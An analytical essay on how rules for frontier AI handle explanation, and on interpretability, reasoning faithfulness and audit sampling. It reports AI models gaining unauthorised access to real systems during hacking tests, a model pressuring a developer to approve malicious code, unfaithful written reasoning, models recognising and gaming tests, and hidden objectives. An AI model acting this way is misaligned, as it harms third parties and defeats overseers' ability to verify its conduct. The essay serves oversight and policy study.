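A bank that used a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to refuse mortgages would have to give applicants the same explanations as a bank that used a scorecard, because the duty to explain depends on what a system is used for. But most of a frontier model's work, such as repairing a payroll program or translating letters, involves no decision of this kind. The rules written for frontier models place system-level duties on the developer and give nobody a right to know why a model wrote what it did.

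### What the rules require

| Rule | Legal force | Main duties | Closest it comes to explaining outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Binding | Document and test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Documentation of the design |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary way to show compliance | Detailed testing, outside evaluators in many cases, reports to the Commission | Visible reasoning, as an optional safeguard |
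| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, assess catastrophic risk, report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to bind from January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Internal safety team, outside auditor, control standards, board review | None |

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers all general-purpose models, while Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must document the relevance of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only "as applicable". A provider whose model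 has hundreds of billions of parameters can't describe what most of them do, and will probably argue that this requirement doesn't apply.

The Code of Practice covers testing in more detail. Its signatories give the Commission's AI Office random samples of inputs and outputs from their evaluations, so that staff there can assess the results themselves. The code mentions techniques for inspecting a model's written reasoning, but only as an example of an emerging safeguard.

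American bank supervisors exclude generative AI from their guidance on models, so the main American rules come from states and from the accord. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first law on frontier AI safety. A California Assembly committee analysis calls its approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. According to Mayer Brown's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*, developers must publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new model, and send the state's emergency services office assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

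One type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. To tell deception from an ordinary mistake, the developer needs some idea of why the model acted as it did, but the law doesn't specify how to find out.

Under *SB 53*, large developers write their own frameworks and must then implement them, so the strictness of the duty depends partly on the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute about this. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI developer Anthropic, objected that the company had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended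 the change as necessary for flexibility.

New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, closely follows California's. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, while California's is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies added in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027 each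 company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

An auditor also needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but an AI auditor hired now would first have to agree with the company on what the company is claiming. The federal government's separate framework for reviewing frontier models is of little help because it is voluntary and the administration had not published it as of September, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter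 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

### Tracing a model's internal steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, contains the best-known estimate of how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by current standards, using attribution graphs, which diagram the internal steps between a prompt and an answer. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

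A single artificial neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using features, units that more often correspond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. For each prompt they then:

1. recorded which features were active
2. calculated how strongly each feature affected later ones and the answer
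3. removed the weak connections and grouped similar features
4. suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This kind of experiment gives better evidence than a SHAP score because it tests the explanation on the model itself.

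Another example shows why the model's own account can't replace the graph. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it produced an unfaithful post hoc explanation that described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

The quarter doesn't estimate the share of ordinary use that the researchers could explain, because they chose the prompts themselves. An attribution graph also approximates only part of a calculation, whereas a rule in a hybrid model determines the whole decision. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, reports that the imitation network picked the same next word as the original in only about half of cases. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms to represent whatever the features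 miss, so even a successful explanation leaves part of the calculation unexplained.

The work is also slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 10,000 such prompts would take one person about 17 years of full-time work, even if every attempt succeeded. AI systems could do some of this reading, but someone would then have to check their explanations.

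*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) tried to fill a gap in the graphs by extending them to attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took an approach closer to Rudin's advice to build readable models in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero. The parts of these models that handled simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, but such models take much more computing power to train. Neither method can yet explain the everyday output of a frontier model.

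### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, and it exists for nearly every difficult task, so it seems to solve the problem of coverage. But it is still unclear whether the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave a model each question twice, once as normal and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. For a set of such switches, the measure is approximately

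$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

Across six types of hint, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the other 75 per cent, Claude's reasoning gave a plausible argument that left out the real cause of its answer. The unfaithful passages were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025 and their developers have replaced them several times, so the percentages may be quite wrong for the models of late 2026, but the test still works on any model that shows its reasoning.

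METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a more favourable view of written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can use a simple hint without writing out any reasoning, but it usually can't do a complicated task that way. When METR's researchers made the hints hard enough that a model had to work through them, its written reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used them.

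A model's written reasoning may therefore be more useful for noticing a complicated plan than for explaining a simple choice, and a credit refusal is closer to a simple choice. A single fact in an applicant's file could tip the model towards refusal without appearing in its reasoning. An American lender that copied the reasoning into a refusal letter could easily give the applicant a false reason.

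The reasoning can also become less informative if training rewards it for looking good. According to a section heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". A supervisor who wanted to rely on written reasoning would need to know how the developer trained the model, as well as how it scored on a faithfulness test.

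### How much the unexplained part matters

Suppose a developer could do far better than this and faithfully explain 95 per cent of a model's outputs. Reviewers draw 10,000 of the explained outputs at random, read the explanations and find no harm. If the true rate of harm among explained outputs were $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ samples would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the reviewers can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

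$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 samples the limit is 0.03 per cent. The reviewers know nothing about the other outputs, so in the worst case all of them are harmful. If $u$ is the unexplained share, the overall harm rate $h$ satisfies

$$h\le(1-u)\frac{3}{n}+u=0.95\times 0.0003+0.05\approx 5.03\%.$$

Nearly all of the 5.03 per cent limit comes from the 5 per cent of outputs that the developer cannot explain. Reviewing a million explained outputs instead of 10,000 would lower the limit only to just over 5 per cent. If the developer could explain only a quarter of outputs, the limit would be about 75 per cent.

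Nobody thinks that every unexplained output is harmful, and reviewers can often test one directly. If the model has written a program, for instance, they can run it. Suppose they also draw $m$ unexplained outputs at random, test them and find no harm. To keep 95 per cent confidence in the combined result, they can apply a 97.5 per cent standard to each sample, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7:

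$$h\le(1-u)\frac{3.7}{n}+u\,\frac{3.7}{m}.$$

| Explained outputs reviewed | Unexplained outputs tested | Highest harm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 5.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 5.00% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.22% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.054% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.037% |

A hundred tests of unexplained outputs are far more useful than 990,000 extra reviews of explained ones, so a developer with a limited budget should spend it on testing the outputs it cannot explain.

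However, if reviewers can recognise harm by testing an output, they could test the explained outputs too and wouldn't need the explanations. Explanations add most when the harm doesn't show in the output. For example, a program might pass every test and still contain a deliberate weakness, or a research summary might omit the one study that mattered. For such harms, testing the unexplained outputs may tell reviewers very little, and the limit stays close to 5 per cent.

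The calculation also makes several assumptions that a frontier model could break:

- The explanations are faithful, and reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they caught only half of the harmful outputs, the 3 would become a 6. If they could never catch a certain type, the calculation would say nothing about that type.
- The samples come at random from the model's real use, and future use will resemble it.
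- The developer knows the unexplained share, and the outputs are independent of each other. If one flaw affects thousands of similar outputs, 10,000 samples contain less information than they appear to.
- The model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
- All harms count equally.

### Rare failures and tests that a model may recognise

Adding up harms of different sizes can give a misleading picture of a frontier model. Suppose a model makes a $10 mistake in one of every thousand outputs and a $1 billion mistake in one of every 100 million. The smaller mistakes cost an average of one cent per output, and the larger ones cost an average of $10 per output. To rule out failures as rare as the larger mistake by random sampling, reviewers would need to check about 300 million outputs and find none.

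Anthropic has carried out a search on this scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected to the real internet.

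The company found three of the incidents by examining about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

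If each incident had filled one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of them. Anthropic found them because it knew what to look for. A targeted search is much better than random sampling at finding a known type of failure, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how often other types occur. A scan for internet access would miss a model that gave subtly bad advice. Anthropic also used a Claude model to judge the flagged transcripts, so the result depends on how well that model detects misconduct by other versions of Claude.

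Testing is harder still if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (October 2026) reports that Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they noticed they were being tested.

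The test results would look equally good whether the training had improved or the models had recognised the test. If the training improved, the results should hold in ordinary use, but if the models recognised the test, 10,000 clean results would show only how they behave in tests. Cotra raises a similar problem with published alignment scores, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. She writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

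### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one attempt to judge overall risk without explaining most outputs. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, counts 186 pages and three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument about misalignment consists of a series of claims, including these:

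| Claim | Anthropic's confidence |
|---|---|
| The models have no strong abilities that they conceal | Having them is "unlikely" |
| No severe misalignment runs through all of a model's behaviour unnoticed | Its presence is "very unlikely" |
| Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little harm | Expected harm is "low" |
| Safeguards would stop a catastrophe caused by misalignment that appears only in certain situations | "Likely" |
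| Safeguards would stop one caused by unnoticed misalignment in all situations | "Somewhat likely" |

Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is the frontier-model equivalent of a residual decision. A model could behave well in almost every conversation and still fail in the few where it has access to something dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The report's other stated limits include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

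METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

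The review doesn't rest on explanations of the models' outputs. If a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, the reasons for its behaviour matter less. A regulator can test capability without understanding the model, although it has to consider whether the test shows the model's full capability. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and a developer that relied on it would eventually have to replace it with evidence about alignment or safeguards.

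That point may be close. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

The October review also has limits as an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the November review, METR had access to much more non-public data. Anthropic could still redact such information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. The White House accord doesn't appear to give auditors a similar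 right, so an auditor hired under it may have to negotiate one.

### How far credit and medicine can serve as models

Credit law works because each decision has a fixed form. The lender approves or refuses one applicant, who receives the result and has a reason to ask about it. If a frontier model writes faulty software for a hospital supplier, the harm may fall on patients who have never heard of the model and so don't know to ask about it. The supplier receives the software and can ask for an explanation, but it cares more about whether the software works.

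An explanation can still help the user, as it does when a doctor checks a recommendation. But a doctor has expert knowledge and checks one recommendation at a time, whereas a model that works alone for a day may take thousands of steps. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of 5,000 steps would need about 42 hours to check one day's work. She could instead review only the steps that can't be undone, such as deleting data or sending money, and would want something close to an individual explanation before each one goes ahead.

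Medicine offers a better argument for accepting a system on evidence of performance. But the IDx-DR trial tested the system on one question per patient, whereas a frontier model answers millions of different questions, many of which have no agreed answer. Its developer can run something like a clinical trial for a particular use, such as reading eye scans, but not for the model as a whole. A frontier model may also be able to recognise that it is in a trial, which a medical device can't do.

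The comparison works best for tasks whose results a machine can check. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm each step, and nobody has to know how the model found the proof. Software is partly checkable in this way, since tests can show that a program gives the right results but not that it is free of hidden weaknesses. A company could let a model work alone on tasks with checkable results and require a person's approval for the rest. This would resemble a hybrid model whose gate sorts outputs by whether somebody can verify them.

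### Whether to require interpretability evidence

A law could require developers, before releasing a model, to show regulators evidence about what happens inside it, such as attribution graphs or tests of particular features. The main argument for this is that behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that is safe from one that only behaves safely in tests, while internal evidence might.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety document published with the model, describes an experiment of this type. Researchers located internal features associated with recognising an artificial situation and suppressed them during tests. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests, which suggests that the model's ordinary scores were somewhat too favourable, a problem that no amount of ordinary testing could have revealed.

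*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about what access an auditor needs. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the exercise doesn't show that access to the internals alone would have been enough. It still supports giving the accord's auditors more access than a customer has.

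The strongest objection to a requirement is that the methods aren't ready. If graphs give insight for a quarter of hand-picked prompts, a developer could comply by explaining the easy ones, and a regulator might mistake clear diagrams for proof of safety. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wanted the field to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027, but that it was too young for anyone to know what a law should require. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the methods are too error-prone to rely on alone and should be used alongside others.

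These objections are stronger against a pass mark, such as a rule that developers must explain 80 per cent of outputs, than against a duty to disclose. A developer could report which behaviours it had tried to explain, how it chose them, how often it failed and what its error terms left out. Developers could therefore report even with immature methods, and the report would show how immature they were. The duty also wouldn't reward developers for counting easy outputs, provided they had to show how they chose their examples.

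The alternative is to rely on behavioural tests and limit what the model can do. Even if nobody understands how a model works, a company can deny it access to payment systems or run it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. Like the output floor for banks, such limits reduce the damage from a failure without making the failure less likely. They also work against failures that nobody has thought of, which a targeted search or an attribution graph may miss.

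But limits can fail. Anthropic's four incidents occurred because a supposedly closed test environment was open, and Mowshowitz's list of disclosures in the August report includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Limits also cost money, because a model can't do much work for a company without access to its systems. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to loosen them as a model's test record grows, even if the model could recognise most of those tests as tests.

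The methods available at the end of 2026 can't explain every output of a frontier model, so a duty to do so would amount to a ban on these models. Requiring a minimum share of explained outputs would reveal little about rare failures. A more workable rule would require tight limits wherever a failure could be catastrophic, and would let developers relax them only with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour in tests. That evidence could come from interpretability, from monitoring real use, or from showing that the model lacks the necessary capabilities. No current rule explicitly ties looser limits to such evidence, but an auditor could begin with questions that developers ought to be able to answer: what share of the model's behaviour they can't explain, how many of those outputs they have tested, and whether the model could detect that it was being tested.
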